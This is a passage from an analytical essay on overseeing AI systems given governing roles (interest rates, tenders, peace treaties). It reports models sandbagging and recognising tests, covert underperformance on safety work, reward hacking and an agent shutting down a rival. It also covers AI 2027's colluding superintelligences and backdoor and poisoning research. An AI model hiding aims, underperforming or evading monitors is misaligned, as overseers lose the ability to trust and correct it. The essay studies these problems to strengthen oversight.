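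The argument assumes that AI will do much of the work of the state and that a secret loyalty can stay secret. Neither Diella nor the Emirates' advisers have replaced soldiers or police, and human prosecutors investigated AKSHI. Hiding a loyalty would also take skilled engineers, any of whom might report it. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering, and tests for hidden aims may not be good enough to make up for it.

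An AI with a secret loyalty could do harm without a coup. If it set interest rates, it might follow its mandate except in the months before an election, when it would choose the lowest rate the data could justify. Each choice would look reasonable, and there might be only a few in a decade. An AI mediator that slightly favoured one country might need to act on that preference only once, when it proposed the border.

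Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties, prevent staff from tampering with them and train them not to help anyone take power illegally. They also want several parties to share control of the most capable systems. Albania could make a modest start by moving Diella out of an agency that answers to the prime minister and requiring an independent body to approve every change to Diella's instructions.

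### What administrative law can offer

Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue their own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American law deals with this. His subject is letting AI systems help govern AI, for instance by proposing how risky a model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly, but most of the legal rules he draws on apply to government agencies in general.

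The first rules limit what a legislature may delegate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. Caputo suggests that people may similarly need to keep some decisions for themselves instead of delegating them to AI, or at least supervise them closely, and gives the military use of autonomous AI as an example.

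Other rules help judges to oversee experts whose work they don't fully understand. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned a regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had not explained why it could not simply require airbags. The judges only had to decide whether the regulator had considered this obvious alternative, not which device saved more lives. An agency also has to defend a decision on the grounds it relied on at the time and can't invent better ones afterwards.

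Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures in the same way. He is hopeful that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually reveal more about its real reasons than courts ever learn about an agency's. Without such methods, the rule would constrain an AI less than it constrains people. Officials who invent a justification have to agree on a story and may leave emails that contradict it, while a superintelligence could write a consistent, convincing record for any decision in seconds.

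American agencies also usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. Caputo values this partly because the people affected often know things that the agency does not. He would have AI systems consider and respond to such comments, and he thinks an accountable person might still need to approve important decisions. But he warns that legislators and judges who second-guess every technical choice lose the benefit of delegating it. He calls his analysis preliminary and leaves the exact rules for later work.

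These rules suit tenders well. A parliament can state the criteria, the AI can explain each score, and a losing bidder can appeal. Albania went in the wrong order by giving Diella a title a year before officials had finished the specifications.

Setting interest rates fits this approach less well. The Fed's statutory goals provide a principle to follow, but judges do not review its rate decisions, and publishing a proposed rate for comment would move markets before the decision took effect. A central bank could more easily invite comments on the AI's mandate and on each new version of the system.

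The usual legal checks fit peace talks worst of all. American law exempts foreign affairs from the requirement to invite public comment, courts are reluctant to second-guess diplomacy, and negotiators have to keep their instructions secret. That leaves ratification as the main legal check on a treaty that an AI had negotiated.

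## Checking a system more capable than its checkers

Ratification, court review and public hearings all depend on someone who can judge what the decision-maker has done. AI developers already face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published its argument for one such decision, and outside reviewers published their assessments of it.

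### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risks from its model Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic raised the rating because of how the models behaved in tests meant to bring out their worst tendencies, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

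Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. According to the report, the models probably have no strong abilities that testers have missed, and severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from it. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned in all its behaviour and nobody knows, the company considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work.

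In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, since a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its aims are. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

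METR's review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might automate research in some field. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because other tests had shown that the model was not capable enough. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. By November that reason had weakened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. Anthropic's models are now improving almost twice as fast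 as before, so no one will be able to rely on their limited capability for long.

A superintelligence would, by definition, have the abilities that these models lacked. The case for trusting it would then rest on its alignment and the safeguards around it, where METR found the evidence weakest. Even the finding of limited capability depends on tests that a model might deliberately fail, which is known as sandbagging. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, explains that Anthropic accepts this possibility in its report.

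Reviewers also need access. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which depends on company policy, with the strict independence expected of bank examiners. A government that let an AI set interest rates could write similar inspection rights into law.

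An inspector with full access would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too.

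### What a clean record can prove

The obvious alternative is to let the system work under supervision and see whether it fails. Suppose an AI breaks its mandate in a fraction p of its decisions, and that the decisions are independent of one another. The chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record would be very unlikely if p were large, so such a record rules out large values of p. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

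(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The approximation is poor when there are few decisions, so the table uses the exact equation.

| Clean record | Number of decisions | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty | 1 | 95% |
| Five treaties | 5 | 45% |
| One year of rate decisions | 8 | 31% |
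| Ten years of rate decisions | 80 | 3.7% |
| 375 years of rate decisions | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A committee that meets eight times a year would need 375 years of decisions without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 decisions. If one decision failed, it would need about 590 years. A negotiator's record hardly helps, since one successful treaty is compatible with almost any failure rate.

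These figures are also optimistic because they assume that someone would recognise a failure and that every decision is an equally good test. An AI that favoured the government only at the last meeting before each presidential election would face one relevant decision every four years, so 3,000 such decisions would take 12,000 years. The count must also restart, at least partly, whenever engineers replace the model. If the central bank installed a new version each year, no version would get beyond the third row of the table.

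Driverless taxis are an example of what an adequate record looks like. Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, according to Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*. Waymo started on easy suburban streets with safety drivers before expanding. Its cars make a huge number of decisions, and people generally agree on what a crash is. An AI tested alongside a human interest-rate committee would make only eight recommendations a year, and people would disagree much more about which were mistakes.

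### When the system knows it is being tested

Simulated meetings could quickly supply 3,000 decisions. These count as evidence only if the system behaves as it would when the stakes are real, and there are signs that it might not.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

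A model that considers whether something might be a test may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may behave no differently. But overseers can't assume that it makes no difference. If they pessimistically counted only the remaining 4% of trials, 3,000 clean simulations would count as only 120. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, and they would need 75,000 clean simulations to bring it back down to 0.1%. If a system recognised every test, no number of simulations would be enough, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at recognising tests than Mythos 5.2.

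Models have also made the opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An AI that has rehearsed thousands of imaginary meetings might likewise treat a real one as another exercise.

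Models also cheat on tasks, partly because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises their score, which may include fooling the program that does the scoring. According to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, Anthropic threw away three days of training for one model in February after finding unwanted behaviour. It later found problems, including opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of the model's active training environments. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

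The same problem would arise with setting interest rates or negotiating peace treaties. An AI trained to keep wars from restarting within five years might propose a treaty that holds for exactly that long.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that models in recent incidents acted of their own volition. It describes their tactics as learned and attributes the danger to powerful software that people have built or used badly. That may well be right about motives, but it doesn't help a central bank very much, because a bad interest rate does the same damage whether an AI chose it out of habit or in pursuit of a secret aim. The distinction would matter later, when engineers tried to correct the fault.

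### Looking inside the system

If behaviour is weak evidence, overseers could try to examine the computation behind it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than written by programmers. In the inflation model, the government's temptation came from k, the extra output that politicians want. An interpretability tool that could measure an AI's k would remove much of the uncertainty about whether someone had changed it.

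No such tool exists yet. Developers can more easily read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, but that text may not show how the model reached its decision. HotNews.ro reports that some unreleased models are getting better at producing misleading explanations.

The AI's written reasoning is still worth reading. If it showed that the AI had considered the date of an election when choosing an interest rate, officials would have grounds to suspend the AI. Reassuring reasoning would be much weaker evidence that the AI could be trusted, because it might be incomplete or misleading, and officials would have no independent account of the AI's reasoning to compare it with.

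In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### AI systems that check each other

People could also use one capable AI to check another. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, each points out flaws in the other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise the flaws once one of the systems has pointed them out, not find them unaided.

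A judge working alone can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, a debate between two perfect players lets the same judge settle a much larger class of problems, called PSPACE, which includes working out who can force a win in many board games. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

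In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues later ran a similar test with language models as debaters and people as judges. The judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while two models that had read them argued for opposite answers. The models could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

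In a debate about interest rates, the judge would have fewer genuine quotations to rely on. If one AI argued for 4% and another for 4.5%, the second could show that the first had overlooked a fall in rents, and an economist could confirm it. But nobody could look up what inflation would be at each rate. Beth Barnes and Christiano also described a theoretical problem in 2020. A long argument can contain a mistake that even an honest and equally capable opponent can't locate, so the judge can't reliably tell the argument from a sound one.

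Developers already rely on AI checkers because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other incident as serious, but how reassuring that is depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude.

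A central bank that relied on one AI to audit another would want to know that the auditor was trying, and there is some reason to worry that it might not be. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when researchers described a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when they described a matching task as capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model often did not say it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not underperform in this way. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra's underperformance was strategic. Marcus Williams, one of its researchers, thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse them.

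A chain of checkers can also drift from the original task. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent working for approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which is not quite the same as learning to do the job well. If AI agents supervise other agents, with a person at the top, errors add up from level to level, and the person sees only that every agent below has approved.

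### Reasons that an overseer can test

Asking for an explanation doesn't solve this by itself. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations help more when they give the reader something to check.

Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with the condition under which it would have been different. Suppose an AI sets the policy rate at 4.25%, gives wage growth of 4% a year as the reason, and states that it would have chosen 4% if wage growth had been below 3%. The central bank can give a copy of the system the same information with wage growth changed to 2.5%. If the copy still chooses 4.25%, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

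This is a much better test than reading the minutes, and legislators could understand the result without following the AI's economics. But the copy might recognise the altered figures as a test, and an AI could accurately describe how wages affect its decision while leaving out another factor that also affects it. Lumbroso tried the general approach on his own software projects and presents those cases as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

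### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics is the one field where people can already rely on work far beyond their own ability. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. There is also a version of the proof for Lean, a program that uses fixed rules to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. This checking requires no mathematical insight. Someone who trusts Lean and has carefully read the statement of the theorem does not need to trust the system that found the proof.

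The method works because mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly, but there is no exact statement of what makes an interest rate good. Economists could write down a model of the economy and a formula for the losses from inflation and unemployment, and an AI could then prove that a certain rate minimizes those losses in the model. That rate might not be best for the real economy, since the experiments with trained programs showed that the best policy in one simulated economy can be quite different in another. People also have to choose how much weight the formula gives to unemployment.

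"A just peace" is even harder to define, because the two sides have often been fighting over what justice requires. Writing a definition precise enough for a proof checker would mean settling most of the dispute first.

Proof can still limit the damage from a bad decision. Even if an AI's judgement is impossible to verify, engineers could prove that the short program passing its decisions to the markets never moves the policy rate by more than half a percentage point at a meeting and never acts without a valid signature from the committee. That limit would have ruled out the Fed's emergency cut of March 2020, so the law would need an exception and someone to invoke it. For a treaty, software could confirm that the coordinates in the text describe a continuous line and put each named town on the side the text says. This check might have caught the boundary commission's error over Fort Cadorna,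 but it could not settle whether Badme should be in Eritrea.

### Why people trust a human central banker

No human governor could pass the tests above either. Kevin Warsh had served on the Fed's board from 2006 to 2011 when Trump nominated him as chair. Even if he had made no mistakes at the 40 or so meetings he served through, the 3/n calculation would not rule out a failure rate of about one meeting in 13. The senators who confirmed him must have relied on something besides the statistics.

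Colleagues from the rest of the governor's career had watched him argue and change his mind, and could tell senators about it. People also understand what tempts other people. Governments know that officials may want money, fame or a job at a bank, so they require them to disclose their investments and restrict their next employment. An AI's training, however, could leave it with an aim that nobody has thought to look for. A corrupt governor also risks prison, and it is unclear what an equivalent threat to an AI would be. A court could punish the company that built it, which gives the company a reason to be careful but does not deter the system itself.

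People also trust central bankers partly because a governor can't do very much harm alone, which is the reason METR gave for trusting Anthropic's models. A governor has one vote and works at the same speed as colleagues who know as much economics. If one governor wanted to wreck the currency, the others would probably notice, and could outvote that governor even if they didn't. A single superintelligent governor, whether an AI or a person, would not be limited in this way.

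A defender of AI can reply that human minds are opaque as well. Nobody can inspect a central bank governor's brain, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, two presidents of regional Fed banks, had long careers and good reputations. Both stepped down in 2021 after newspapers reported on investments they had traded during the pandemic, which came to light through disclosure forms.

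Engineers can also test an AI in ways they couldn't test a person, who would remember the earlier attempts. They can copy the AI, restore the copy to its exact state before a decision, change one fact and run it again a thousand times. If the AI has proposed a border, for example, they can swap the two countries' names throughout the evidence and see whether the border moves.

This advantage is real, and for today's models it may already outweigh some of what people offer instead. It shrinks as systems get better at recognising tests. Overseers could respond by making the real decision look like one of the tests. At each FOMC meeting, the central bank could run 375 copies of the AI, give one the true figures and the others slightly different ones, and use only the decision based on the true figures. None of the copies would know whether its choice counted. With eight meetings a year, the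 bank would collect 3,000 decisions in one year rather than in 375.

The scheme would work only if the copies could not find out the true figures, and a superintelligence might infer them from very little information. Somebody would also have to recognise a bad choice among the 3,000. The scheme would be harder to use in peace talks. A mediator spends months with two governments whose war is in the news. To hide the real talks among hundreds of false ones, overseers would have to invent hundreds of wars and envoys who could argue with the mediator.

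## A treaty negotiated and kept by AI systems: the AI 2027 scenario

When two rival governments use AI to make peace, each has to check the other government as well as the AI. The most detailed account of how this could go wrong is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In both of its endings, superintelligent systems negotiate a settlement between the two countries and design another AI to uphold it.

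The story is a forecast in narrative form, not evidence of what AI systems will do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future in detail is valuable. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has an 11% chance of coming true as told. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The story is still useful for thinking about treaties because it shows, step by step, how a fraudulent settlement could pass its inspections.

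### Two imagined settlements

In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. In late 2027 China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president why they should stop while they are winning, and he rejects the offer. In 2028 the American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each AI also persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

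By 2029 both countries have huge new arsenals, and their governments agree to stop the buildup. At the suggestion of their AIs, they also agree to replace the two AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware, and both countries replace their old chips with the new ones under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of the two misaligned systems, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

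In the second ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers catch their most advanced model deceiving them, shut it down and build more transparent ones. The last of these, Safer-4, is a superintelligence that actually serves its American owners. At a summit in June 2028, Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

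A month later, even in this hopeful ending, China's negotiator, DeepCent-2, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space for the Americans, and DeepCent-2 will take the rest and abandon China. They also write a decoy peace treaty for the public. Consensus-1 appears again, this time with orders to enforce the treaty regardless of any later instructions or attempts to retrain it. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while China's leaders hear only about the decoy. In 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage its response to mass protests, and the government falls in a coup.

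### Why the inspections miss the fraud

In both endings, monitors can confirm that the new chips run Consensus-1 but cannot tell what it will do, because only the two systems that designed it can understand it. In the second ending, the decoy and the real treaty share an enforcement mechanism, so an honest inspector could examine it and find nothing wrong.

The June summit shows why a warning from one government may not convince the other. The Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and say they can prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models run the tests and find no problem, but the Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the results. Lie detectors would not settle the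 dispute either, because China would not trust American ones and Chinese ones might also be compromised.

This requires two AIs with different aims to bargain in secret and never make a revealing mistake. The scenario itself gives reason to doubt that they could, because its researchers expose OpenBrain's earlier model, Agent-4, by asking several isolated copies the same detailed questions and getting contradictory answers. Real governments could try something similar, and they could at least refuse to let their two systems design a successor together.

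### How the forecasts have moved

In a November 2025 note added to *AI 2027*, its authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that they then pushed their forecasts back to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and about 2034 for superintelligence.

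In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, tracks the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. His median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They conceded that China did not appear to have merged its AI projects, although in the scenario it has done so by then. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

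Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group's latest update goes too far, and puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI that the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly than in the scenario. For a treaty, the exact date matters less than whether governments can inspect AI systems by then.

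### The case for advice that both sides trust

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, made the hopeful case in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks AI could be more transparent than people are, which would let governments show each other how a system works. Rival governments could each train an AI to predict events accurately and use the same techniques to find out what it has concluded. Shulman expects the systems would give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived. If both governments' own systems predicted that a war would end in stalemate, they would have less to argue about.

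He thinks this is relatively easy once the technology is mature and every country can build such systems itself. It is harder before then, when one country is well ahead. The country behind can't judge the leader's model, and the leader may not want to hand over the weights, because much of its bargaining power comes from its lead.

Having the weights might not be enough. Shulman points out that if the CIA had planted weaknesses in Windows, Russia and China could not be sure of finding them all. An AI can also have a hidden trigger, an input that changes its behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

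The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both governments could examine the training data and repeat the training themselves. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, since people have slipped deliberate flaws into open-source programs. But he thought more records would give someone cheating more chances to make a mistake.

He also proposed that the weaker country use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger one. The weaker AI could make the stronger one commit to a method before each experiment, run it on camera and keep its answers consistent. Like AI debate, this could fail if the stronger AI hid a flaw in a long argument. Shulman claimed only that cross-examination might close some of the gap, perhaps on a few critical questions.

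### What AI could do about the obstacles to peace

Fearon attributes war to secrets that governments can't safely share, promises they can't be held to, and goods that are hard to divide. AI might help with all three, but each use depends on something people would have to verify first.

In the earlier example, A thought it had an 80% chance of winning a war and B thought A's chance was 50%, so no split satisfied both. Suppose both show their secret war plans to an AI, which announces only that A's chance is 60%. If both believe that estimate, there are again splits that both prefer to fighting.

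Physicists have designed something similar for nuclear weapons. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston describe how an inspector could fire neutrons through a warhead at detectors that already hold the negative of a genuine warhead's image. If the warhead is genuine, the two images cancel out and the inspector learns nothing about its design, but a fake leaves a pattern. Someone must first establish that the warhead used for comparison is genuine.

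For an AI to judge war plans, both governments would also have to know that the plans were real, that the AI had judged them well, and that only the number would be disclosed. They would have to limit the questions too, because if B could move an imaginary division north and ask again, changes in the number would gradually reveal where A meant to attack.

**Promises.** In another earlier example, A could promise to accept 40% of the territory permanently, but would be strong enough to demand 70% a year later. An AI could enforce the promise if it controlled A's assets and could impose a penalty worth more than 30% of the territory's value each year. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a more drastic version, in which the enforcer runs on each country's own computers. If a country broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips with ones that run the enforcer, it would have to fight that 30%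 of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

People would first have to verify that the AI put the treaty above everything else and that country A couldn't disable it. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that nobody can build such a system today, but expect it to be easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. Alignment, the hardest problem, would therefore have to be solved first. The AI would also have to recognise violations reliably. If it checked once a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly accusing A each time, it would have a 31% chance of punishing A for a violation it hadn't committed within ten years.

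Egypt and Israel both wanted the Sinai peninsula. Egypt wanted its land back, and Israel wanted to keep the Egyptian army away from its border. Under their 1979 treaty, Egypt recovered the land and accepted limits on its forces there. An AI could look for other trades like this.

This use needs the least verification, because each government can compare a proposed deal with what it expects from fighting. The governments would find it harder to tell whether the AI chose fairly among the deals both would accept. If A would accept anything above 0.5 and B would let A have up to 0.7, an AI secretly loyal to A could propose 0.69. B would still gain by accepting, and could not prove the bias without knowing A's minimum.

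### A border monitor that neither side trusts

Suppose countries A and B agree to keep their tanks 50 kilometres from the border and let an AI examine satellite images for violations. Their engineers train the AI together. Each country suspects the other of planting a trigger in it, such as a pattern on the roofs of the other's tanks that makes the AI ignore them.

Trying out patterns will not settle it, because even a grid of ten by ten black or white squares allows about 10³⁰ patterns, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take 40 trillion years. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a trainer can hide triggers that no practical amount of testing will find. For one simple type of model, even an inspector who has the weights and the training data can't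 detect the tampering.

The two states would therefore need to inspect how their engineers built the monitor and how it operates.

| Inspection | Tampering it could expose | Tampering it could miss | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the training images | Suspicious patterns or false labels | Images that look harmless but teach a trigger | How sharp each side's satellite images are, and which camouflage works |
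| Repeat the training | Changes outside the agreed procedure | A trigger in the agreed data or code | Training methods and the weights |
| Take apart spare computers | Altered chips or software | Flaws the inspectors don't recognise | Chip designs and security weaknesses |
| Trace images back to the satellite | Old or faked images | Tanks hidden under cover | When satellites pass over, and how they protect their data |

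A very small amount of bad data may be enough to corrupt the border monitor. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that 250 documents could plant a simple trigger in language models of very different sizes. If 250 bad images were enough to corrupt the monitor, inspectors who examined a random 1% of the training set would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but they would still have to realise what was wrong with it.

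Both states would need the same data, code and random numbers to repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a trigger by tampering with the random numbers alone. Each state could commit to a secret number before both revealed their numbers and added them together, so that neither controlled the total.

Repeating all the training might cost too much, so the states could divide it into 1,000 stages and repeat a random sample. If a cheat had altered ten stages, repeating 100 would give a 65% chance of catching at least one. Repeating about 260 would raise that to 95%. Even a perfect match would prove only that the engineers had followed the agreed procedure, which is the limit Shulman pointed out.

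The hardware is easier to check. A could build ten identical computers, let B choose one for the monitor, and let B take the other nine apart. If A had tampered with one, B would have a 90% chance of taking that one apart. The states could also limit the monitor to a daily yes or no and have human inspectors follow up. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-5 that handle secrets have subtle ways of passing them to other copies, and a dishonest monitor could hide much more information in a page of written analysis than in one word.

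These inspections check for tampering by the other state. They might not reveal that a monitor had learned the wrong aims even though both sides trained it honestly.

The two states could avoid much of the difficulty by each running its own monitor on the same images and sending people to check when the monitors disagreed. Arms control has long worked partly this way, with each government watching the other through its own satellites. A government could still program its monitor to raise false alarms, and enforcement would be slower, but neither side would have to trust a machine that the other had helped to build.

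### Checking an agreement about AI

Most research on verification between states deals with the easier task of confirming that a country has kept a promise to limit its AI development. Inspectors can count chips and monitor how they are used without determining a model's goals.

Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss four methods: spying, switching chips off, attaching tamper-resistant monitoring devices to them, and AI lie detectors. Switching chips off is the easiest to verify but extremely costly. Each country would probably hide some chips, but a secret site with 5% of the country's earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so the other side might tolerate this for a while.

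Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attempts to break it.

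AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now recommends an agreement of this kind. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox add that the two countries would spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the power that AI brings more widely.

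This reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*, because the governments make their deal before a superintelligence exists. They also rely on inspections that people can understand. That seems much safer than asking two superintelligent systems to design their own overseer.

A treaty still has to appeal to both governments. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. In *AI 2027*, the December 2027 talks fail for a similar reason. Engineers on both sides are already working on ways to enforce a deal, but neither government wants to be seen giving in.

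## Would good decisions be enough? Consent, responsibility and the power to take authority back

Suppose a long public record showed that one AI set interest rates better than the FOMC and that another designed peace settlements that lasted longer than those of human envoys. Suppose also that inspectors were sure neither AI had a hidden aim. Governments would still have to choose between taking the AIs' advice and giving them binding authority.

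### The case for binding authority

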